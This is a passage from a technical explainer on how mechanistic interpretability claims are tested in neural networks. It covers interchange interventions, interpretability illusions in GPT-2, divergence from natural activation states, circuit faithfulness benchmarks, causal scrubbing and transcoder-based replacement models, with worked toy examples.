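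The method still requires some knowledge of the task. For example, to study the carried 1 in addition, the researcher must list the possible answers by calculating each sum with and without the carry.

Using the network's own answers also changes what counts as success. In the simplest version of the rule, a same-input swap succeeds if the network keeps its existing preferences, which it always does, even when its answer is wrong. Correcting the network's mistakes therefore doesn't raise a map's score, but a high score is no evidence that the network can do the task.

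## Swaps that create states no input produces

Behavioural accuracy depends only on internal states that the network reaches without intervention. A swap combines parts of two such states, possibly into a state that no input produces. The network still produces an output, but that output may depend on parts of the network that play no role in normal runs.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a layer has two neurons, H1 and H2, that both hold the same number t on every input, somewhere between 0 and 1. If we plot H1 against H2, the states that inputs produce all lie on the diagonal of a square. Copying H1 from an input with t = 1 into one with t = 0 gives the state (1, 0), which is a corner of the square and about 0.71 from the nearest state that an input can produce.

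The next layer has three units, which together give

output = H2 + max(0, H1 − H2) − max(0, H2 − H1)

In a normal run H1 equals H2, so the last two terms are zero and the output is H2. After the swap the terms are 0, 1 and 0, and the output is 1. Copying H1 in the other direction gives the state (0, 1), and the output is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The output matches the source run's for every swap of H1, so the hypothesis that H1 carries t has an IIA of 100%. Swapping H2 never changes the output. Yet in normal runs t reaches the output through the unit that copies H2, while the other two units stay at zero.

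If we deleted those two units, the network's answer to each input would stay the same, so its behavioural accuracy wouldn't change. But swaps of H1 would do nothing, and swaps of H2 would always work.

Features rarely agree this perfectly, but much weaker dependence also causes the problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single coordinates always produces natural states only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Natural states that form a disc fail this condition even when the two coordinates are uncorrelated. If the disc has a radius of 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from the centre.

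Unnatural states can also lower an IIA. All six failed swaps in the conjunction network produced pairs of values that no input gives.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for any direction whose swap changes the answers as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can succeed by combining two unrelated parts. One part is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on later layers. The other is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies with the input but would change the output if it did.

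Let u be a disconnected direction and w a dormant one, perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. DAS may find the direction halfway between them, v = (u + w)/√2. If the source and base differ by d along u and not at all along w, swapping along v gives

h* = h(b) + (d/2)(u + w)

The swap can only move the state along v, so it moves the state by d/2 along both u and w. The movement along u has no effect on later layers, but the movement along w does. Swapping along u alone would not change the output, and swapping along w alone would not change the state.

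Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is two times the second plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, so the third carries x. For a base of 1 and a source of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons adds half the difference between the inputs, 2, to each of them and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had replaced x, although the third neuron still holds the base's 1. The same happens for every pair, so the IIA is 100%.

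### The order of two names

Their main experiment tested GPT-2 on indirect object identification, with prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 does this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute very little.

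Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in that feed-forward block and another in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to. They swapped between sentences that differed only in name order, so a successful swap makes GPT-2 answer "John". They recorded IIA and the percentage of the gap between the two names' logits that the swap closed. Closing more than 100% of the gap means the average preference reversed.

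They then split each direction into a connected and a disconnected part. In the feed-forward block, the disconnected part is the part that the block's output weights map to zero. In the residual stream, it is the part that has no effect on three of the later attention heads. All figures are percentages.

| What they swapped | Logit gap closed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8 | 0.0 |
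| Learned direction in the block | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its connected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Its disconnected part | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its connected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9 | 0.4 |

The direction in the feed-forward block closed almost half of the gap, but it lost most of this effect without its disconnected part. Swapping the whole block made GPT-2 slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream worked nearly as well without its disconnected part.

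This feed-forward block turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on its output. The two parts of the learned direction had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that the theory predicts will have the largest effect.

Makelov and colleagues also repeated the search in a block with random weights, adding the effect of each swap to the real block's output. They found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned procedure for handling names, so finding such a direction in the trained block is poor evidence that the block learned a procedure of that kind.

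### What the reply disputes

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so an IIA of 4.2% means that the search found nothing. The logit gap can mislead because it can halve without changing any answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%.

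Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so a component that closes half of the gap matters. But even when they swapped 100 dimensions of the feed-forward block, IIA was only 13%, compared with 89% in the residual stream, so a researcher who relied on IIA would have rejected the block.

The illusion was stronger in a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Swapping along a single direction could make GPT-2 XL give another landmark's city, and the effect vanished without the disconnected part. But the researchers trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, with no held-out test. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return one particular answer, and would probably not work for other facts. The first experiment did have a proper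 held-out test, but its IIA was very low.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for the illusion rejects good directions. In the copying network, the third neuron is the direction (0, 0, 1), which splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along the connected part, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the neuron that carries x would count as an illusion.

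Their calculation leaves the connected part at its original length of about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues define swaps for directions of length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes, but so does the illusory direction. This is because the copying network has only one output, so every connected part points along the single direction that this output depends on. Without rescaling, both directions fail, and the illusory one gives 2.6. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions.

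The two teams still disagree about what counts as a network's mechanism. They agree that rotating the hidden layer of the copying network gives an equally valid description in which the supposedly illusory direction carries x. The feed-forward block in GPT-2 might likewise contain two subspaces that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel each other out. Swapping one of them would then reveal real structure. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, because their argument implies that almost every feed-forward block between two communicating components has such a pair. The result with random weights supports them, but they admit that calling an explanation illusory requires a true explanation to compare it with, and that this is hard to define. Geiger co-authored both the reply and the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues published in 2024.

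### Measuring how far an intervention moves a state

Grant and colleagues measured how far common interventions move a network's states from its natural ones. They matched each altered state with a natural state that has the variable values the intervention was meant to produce. They then calculated the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. As a baseline, they compared natural states with other natural states.

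In the network with two matching neurons, for example, swaps turn the natural states (0, 0) and (1, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each altered state is a distance of 1 from the nearest natural one, so the earth mover's distance is 1. Checking each neuron separately would not reveal the change, because each still takes the values 0 and 1 equally often.

They tested three methods:

- adding the average difference between two groups of activations to a state in Llama 3 8B
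- replacing a state in the same model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
- swapping the subspace that Boundless DAS found in the earlier experiment on price brackets.

Divergence exceeded the baseline for all three methods. The results show that divergence from natural states is common, but, as Grant and colleagues stress, they don't show that it invalidates the conclusions researchers have drawn with these methods. Only the third method is an interchange intervention, and Grant and colleagues measured its divergence in one layer of one model.

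### When divergence matters

Divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if it doesn't affect the output. Suppose later layers respond only to whether a number is positive. A swap that replaces 2 with 7 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues add that the steps between the swap and the output may still change, so a researcher who makes a claim about those steps can't ignore the divergence.

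Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. In one of their examples, a state has four numbers and feeds into three units. The network answers A if any unit is above zero, and B otherwise. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit computes

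max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is zero for all four. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the two groups' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network duly answers A. But the first two units are still at zero, and the answer comes entirely from the third, which has risen to 0.5.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest weighted average of natural A states. In this example, that average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which leaves all three units at zero, so the network answers B. They take this as confirmation that the intervention worked only because of the divergence. But no input produces the corrected state either, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The corrected state lies midway between two states that the network classifies as A, yet the network classifies it as B.

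A hidden change may also have no effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, and a number supplied by the context. After the intervention, the network answers A when that number is at most 0.75 and C when it is higher. Under the published weights, natural states lead to C only when the number exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only values up to 0.75 would always see the predicted answer and miss the change.

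### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, they average natural states that have the variable values the swap should produce. Calling this average g and the state after the swap h*, the penalty is

½ ‖h* − g‖² − ½ cos(h*, g)

The first term is smaller when the two states are close together, and the second is smaller when they point in the same direction. A chosen weight determines how much the penalty counts relative to the usual DAS loss.

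On the price-bracket task, a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance while IIA stayed about the same. The researchers had to generate extra inputs for this test because the original data rarely contained the necessary combinations of values.

They also tried a version of the penalty that applies only to divergence along the directions carrying the variables. They built artificial states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 of noise, and trained a small network to sort them into ten classes. Ordinary DAS reached an IIA of 0.997, with an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the meaningful dimensions. Training with the penalty alone gave an IIA of 0.999 and a distance of 0.007. IIA barely changed while the distance fell by more than three quarters, so a near-perfect IIA does not show that the swapped states are natural.

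The penalty also helped when the researchers trained an alignment on four of the classes and tested it on four others. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on the new classes. But the effect was small. Based on the fitted slope, reducing the distance by 0.025 would raise IIA by less than one percentage point. The runs also used three training losses, which might differ in other ways that affect IIA.

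The penalty discourages both harmless and pernicious divergence. It also can't guarantee that a swap won't activate a hidden pathway, since even a small divergence may activate one.

### Does every causal test have to leave the natural states?

One defence of interchange interventions is that all causal tests create unusual conditions, because otherwise they couldn't separate things that normally occur together. In the network with two matching neurons, for example, a swap that keeps H1 and H2 equal has to change them together, so it can't show which of them the output depends on.

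But some swaps produce natural states. In the network whose hidden layer was rotated by 20 degrees, they did so once we used the right coordinates. This is possible when the inputs include every combination of the variables' values. If the variables are correlated only because of how the researcher chose the test inputs, adding inputs that break the correlation may make the mixed states natural.

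When a swap produces a natural state, perfect behavioural accuracy guarantees the predicted answer, as it did in that network. The swap still tests whether the site holds the right part of the state, but it adds no new evidence about how the later layers use it. Eliminating divergence therefore doesn't by itself make IIA more informative.

The defence justifies running tests that create unnatural states, but the results show only how the network responds to those states, which is enough for someone who wants to control it. Makelov and colleagues found that some edits to a model's stored facts closely resemble swaps along a single direction, and can work by activating a dormant pathway. This may explain why such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. The edit still works, but its success doesn't show where the fact was stored.

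### Telling a discovered mechanism from an activated one

High behavioural accuracy doesn't show whether a swap has found a mechanism the network normally uses or activated a dormant one. A pathway that is inactive on every natural input doesn't affect behavioural accuracy, whatever it does after a swap. Keeping only the inputs that the network answers correctly doesn't solve this, because the unnatural states arise only when the researcher combines activations from different inputs.

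A more useful check is to record which units are silent in normal runs and see whether the swap activates them. This would expose the two extra units in the network with matching neurons. For a direction found by DAS, researchers can also remove the disconnected part, repeat the swap, and measure how much the remaining part varies across natural inputs. If the swap loses its effect and the remaining part varies little, this suggests that the direction was dormant.

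Grant and colleagues propose a test for whether a particular divergence is harmless. The researcher fits a flat surface through the natural states nearest to the altered one and calculates the difference between the altered state and the nearest point on that surface. The researcher then adds this difference to many natural states to see whether it can change the output. With the matching neurons, the altered state (1, 0) differs from the diagonal by (0.5, −0.5). Adding this to any natural state raises the output by 0.5, so the divergence isn't harmless. The test is approximate and can miss changes that appear in contexts the researcher didn't try.

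Researchers can also trace which components write to a direction in normal runs and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in the residual stream. The heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the order of the names write to it. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They recommend searching in the residual stream because a signal from earlier layers must pass through it at that position, whereas the signal can bypass a feed-forward block.

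Wu and colleagues reached the same conclusion about where GPT-2 computes the order of the names. In their search, IIA in the residual stream was about 11% before layer 8 and 69% after it. The output of that layer's attention heads alone scored 48%, while the output of its feed-forward block scored 0%.

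## Matching outputs and matching mechanisms in circuit research

Many researchers who study the mechanisms of neural networks don't report IIA, but they still ask both whether an explanation reproduces the network's outputs and whether the network produces them in the way the explanation describes. They often use "faithfulness" for both. In *MIB*, a circuit's faithfulness is how much of the network's output the circuit can preserve, while a causal variable's faithfulness is its IIA. Geiger and colleagues use "faithful" in a sense similar to the second, for algorithms that simplify a network's causal structure. A claim that an explanation is 90% faithful therefore means little unless we know what the researchers changed inside the network and what they compared afterwards.

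### How much of the output a circuit preserves

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with the connections between them. To test a circuit, researchers run the network on an input and replace the activations outside the circuit with those from a second input, called the counterfactual. If the output hardly changes, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour.

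Let m be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for the counterfactual. *MIB* calculates

faithfulness = ( m(circuit) − m(nothing) ) / ( m(network) − m(nothing) )

where m(nothing) is the result of replacing every component. Suppose m is 4 in the full network and −4 when everything is replaced. A circuit with an m of 2 then has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. In this example any circuit above 0.5 still prefers the right answer, so 0.75 doesn't mean that the circuit is right three times out of four. Differences can also cancel if researchers average m over inputs before dividing. A circuit with an m of 8 on one input and 0 on another would match a network with an m of 4 on both.

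Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. *MIB* therefore uses two scores, each based on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so it rewards circuits that outperform the network. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises any difference from the network's performance. If faithfulness were about 1.2 at nearly every size, CPR would be about 1.2 and CMD about 0.2. CMD is better for learning the network's whole algorithm, including the parts that hurt its performance.

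The table shows some of *MIB*'s 2025 results. The CMD columns are for sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something, and lower is better. The last column is for the small transformer that the researchers trained to have a known circuit. It gives the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it, so higher is better and random ranking would score 0.5.

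| Method for finding the circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen 2.5 | Ranking of known connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Replace each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Estimate each effect from gradients, with average activations as replacements | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Estimate each effect from gradients, with counterfactual activations | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
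| As above, but average the gradients over several steps between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

Replacing each connection in turn measures its individual effect exactly. This method found the best circuits in GPT-2 but ranked the known connections worse than chance. The researchers suggest that it had too few examples because it is so slow, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together. Using average activations instead did worse in GPT-2, with a CMD about ten times as high, but ranked the known connections better. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests use different networks and the CMD test uses counterfactual activations, which favours methods that do the same. Still, a method that preserves outputs well isn't necessarily good at finding the connections a network uses.

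The choice of counterfactual also changes what the test measures. If the counterfactual replaces one of the two names with a random name, the circuit only has to rank the correct name above one that never appears in the sentence. A circuit can also have high faithfulness without needing all its parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the full model.

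Circuit faithfulness, like behavioural accuracy, is measured by comparing outputs, but it compares a circuit's outputs with the full network's rather than with the right answers. Llama 3.1 8B correctly completes only 71% of the sentences about two people, yet its best circuits for that task match its outputs closely, with a circuit-model distance (CMD) of 0.01. It answers 93% of easy science questions correctly, but its best circuits for those match less closely, with a CMD of 0.11.

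The test resembles IIA less closely. It swaps activations between inputs, but the only prediction is that replacing the parts outside the circuit won't matter, so it is closest to the strict accuracy that Gupta and colleagues measure, except that they swap parts one at a time. The test doesn't require researchers to say what any component inside the circuit represents, and the full network always passes as a circuit of itself. That is how Méloux and colleagues could find hundreds of interpretations for a typical circuit with perfect accuracy.

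### Causal scrubbing

Researchers can test claims about what the components represent with *Causal Scrubbing*, a method Redwood Research published in 2022. They state a hypothesis much as for IIA, by pairing variables in an algorithm with parts of the network. They then replace activations wherever the hypothesis implies that this won't affect performance, and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

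1. Choose a reference input at random and start from the network's output.
2. Look at the components that feed directly into this point. For each one that the hypothesis pairs with a relevant variable, draw a random input that gives the variable the same value as the reference does.
3. Compute that component's activation by repeating the procedure from step 2, with the new input as the reference.
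4. For all the components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant at this point, use their activations on a single random input.
5. Compute the output and its loss. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the results.

A score of 100% means the average loss equals that of the untouched network, and 0% means it equals the loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs.

We can apply this to the conjunction network, using accuracy instead of loss. If the reference is "True, True", H1 comes from a random input where p is True and H2 from a random input where q is True. The network outputs True for only one of the four equally likely combinations, the one where both inputs are "True, True". For the other three references, it always correctly outputs False. The scrubbed accuracy is therefore (1/4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 81.25%. Shuffling the right answers would give 62.5% on average,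 so the hypothesis recovers (81.25 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5) = 50% of the performance.

Redwood Research tested a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and for an opening one at the start, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When the researchers also specified how the first two heads get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88% of the performance. It recovered 84% when they did this for the third head instead, and 72% when they did it for all three. More specific hypotheses allow more activations to be replaced with ones from other inputs, and a single run of the most detailed version could combine activations from 51 inputs. The original network had a loss of only 0.0003, so its ordinary mistakes can't account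 for the 28% that this version failed to recover.

They also studied induction, in which a language model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered 35% of the performance. The researchers then revised the account so that the model could match three consecutive tokens instead of one and information could reach the relevant heads by more routes, which raised the figure to 86%. Some of this increase may come from the revised account ruling out less, because when a component is allowed to depend on more information, fewer of its inputs are treated as interchangeable.

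### How scrubbing differs from interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the answer unchanged, while IIA also includes swaps for which the high-level model predicts a new answer. In the conjunction network, the scrubbed accuracy still equals the IIA of 81.25%, because both methods test the same 16 combinations of H1 and H2 against the same answers. For example, when IIA mixes a state where p is True with one where q is True, it compares the output with the high-level model's prediction, True. Scrubbing compares the output of the same mixture with the right answer for the reference input, "True, True", which is also True.

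The results can differ if some combinations of values never occur in the data. If "True, True" were missing, scrubbing would never combine a True p with a True q, and a network that answered False to everything would keep its perfect accuracy. Interchange interventions could still create the combination from "True, False" and "False, True", and the network would fail those swaps. Redwood Research acknowledges that its method can only run tests for which the dataset contains suitable inputs.

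Causal scrubbing also gives a perfect score to the hypothesis that every component stores the entire input. Under that hypothesis, no two different inputs are interchangeable, so scrubbing leaves the model's activations unchanged. Interchange interventions would still copy one component's activation at a time between different inputs, which can show that the components don't behave as claimed.

Causal scrubbing is better than ordinary interchange interventions at detecting when a hypothesis leaves out an important part of the network. Interchange interventions keep everything outside the chosen site at its base value, so the omitted part can still contribute to the output. Scrubbing replaces the omitted part's activations with those from random inputs, which usually damages performance if the network needs that part.

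Causal scrubbing doesn't catch every omission. For example, a network might compute 3x + 2 by adding 3x + 2, x and −x, where the last two parts cancel. When several supposedly irrelevant parts feed into the same point, scrubbing takes their values from the same random input, so x and −x still cancel and a hypothesis that omits them scores 100%. Drawing a separate input for each part would expose the omission. Redwood Research chose the shared input because otherwise the score would depend on arbitrary decisions, such as whether to treat an attention layer as one component or several.

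When one component feeds several others, scrubbing can also give each of them a different version of that component's activation, whereas an ordinary swap gives them all the same version. Scrubbing can therefore combine more inputs and expose mistakes that ordinary swaps miss, but in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

The other main difference is that IIA checks each answer against the high-level model's prediction, while scrubbing compares average performance before and after the replacements. If a network outputs 0 for half its inputs and 1 for the rest, replacements that reversed every output would leave the average output at 0.5. This is less of a concern when the average is of a loss that starts near zero, as in the parentheses network, because any decreases in the loss would be too small to offset much of an increase on other inputs.

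In causal scrubbing, the performance of the untouched network corresponds to behavioural accuracy, and the performance after scrubbing is the closest counterpart to IIA. But the percentage recovered is not straightforward to interpret as a success rate. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, wrote in a comment that he no longer knew how to interpret such numbers, and suggested judging explanations by their usefulness for other tasks, such as finding inputs that make the network fail. He later wrote that the method's negative results had helped persuade the team to stop doing interpretability research. He still considered its measure of how much an explanation explains the most reasonable one by a large margin.

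### Replacement models

Researchers can also train a more readable substitute for part of the network and study that, instead of proposing an algorithm. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, which stands in for the network's feed-forward blocks. The transcoder has millions of features, but only about a hundred are active on each token in the smaller of the two models studied. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. The transcoder is trained to reproduce each block's output, with a penalty for using many features.

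The researchers first measured how often the network still predicts the same next token with the substitute in place. It did so 50% of the time for an 18-layer language model and a transcoder with 10 million features. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so on these prompts the original's behavioural accuracy is 100% and the replacement model's is 50%.

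To study a single prompt, researchers add the substitute model's errors back in as constants and hold the attention patterns fixed. The resulting local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly, but this is not evidence that the two share a mechanism. A substitute whose features did nothing would also match, because the added errors would make up the entire difference.

A substitute can also use a different mechanism when its errors are zero. Suppose a block takes three numbers and outputs their absolute values. The training inputs are (1, 1, 1) and the six inputs in which one number is 1 or −1 and the others are 0. A substitute could have these seven features:

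- For each number, max(0, −x) detects a −1 and writes a 1 in that number's place.
- For each number, max(0, 2x − y − z − 1), where y and z are the other two, detects a 1 on its own and writes a 1 in that number's place.
- The feature max(0, x + y + z − 2) recognises (1, 1, 1) and writes all three 1s.

The memorising substitute activates exactly one feature on each training input and always gives the right output. A substitute that handled each number separately would need three active features for (1, 1, 1), so the sparsity penalty favours the memorising one. But if we change the last number of (1, 1, 1) to 0, the block outputs (1, 1, 0) and the memorising substitute outputs (0, 0, 0). We couldn't find this difference by comparing outputs on the training inputs, because the two agree on all of them.

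Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely a replacement model's response to internal changes matches the original model's. In one test, they removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence predicted by the local replacement model was 0.72. The test checked only the size of the predicted influence, not whether it was an increase or a decrease.

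In another test, they made the same change to the internal state of both models and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error can't be lower than 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even when the change has the ideal size, so most of the error at that point probably came from the direction of the change. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and the size of the changes became especially unreliable.

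The researchers also tested particular explanations, including one for how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". Its substitute has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit.

Some of this confirmation is almost automatic because, with attention held fixed, one feature's direct effect on another follows from the weights that the researchers used to draw the connection. The tests are informative mainly about whether the effect continues to later features and the output as predicted. The researchers also usually changed groups of features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, which makes these tests less demanding than the overall comparison.

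The cross-layer design also risks making a process with several steps look like one step. Suppose one layer writes a vector of length 1, and the next layer responds by writing another of length 1 at right angles to it. If each step has its own feature with an activation of 1, the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2 tanh(c), where c is a positive constant. If a single feature writes both vectors, that term becomes tanh(√2 × c), which is always smaller. With c = 1, the two values are 1.52 and 0.89. Erasing the first vector would stop the second from appearing in the original network, but not in a substitute that uses the single feature.

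Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case of mechanistic unfaithfulness with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In a replacement model with a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen activated one another in sequence, and features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. The cross-layer version merged the repeated steps into features in the first layer. If the original network uses the longer process, the shorter explanation misdescribes its mechanism, even though it is easier to read.

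For replacement models, the counterpart of behavioural accuracy is agreement with the original network on the next token. The perturbation tests are the counterpart of IIA, since they make matching changes in two systems and compare the effects. Unlike IIA, they measure how similar the effects are instead of counting correct answers, and they often push features to values that no input produces. They also compare the network with the replacement model, not with a person's description of the network. When the researchers labelled addition features from text that activated them, they mislabelled a feature for "6 + 9" as one that detects any sum ending in 5. That label would have been wrong even if the replacement model had responded exactly like the original.
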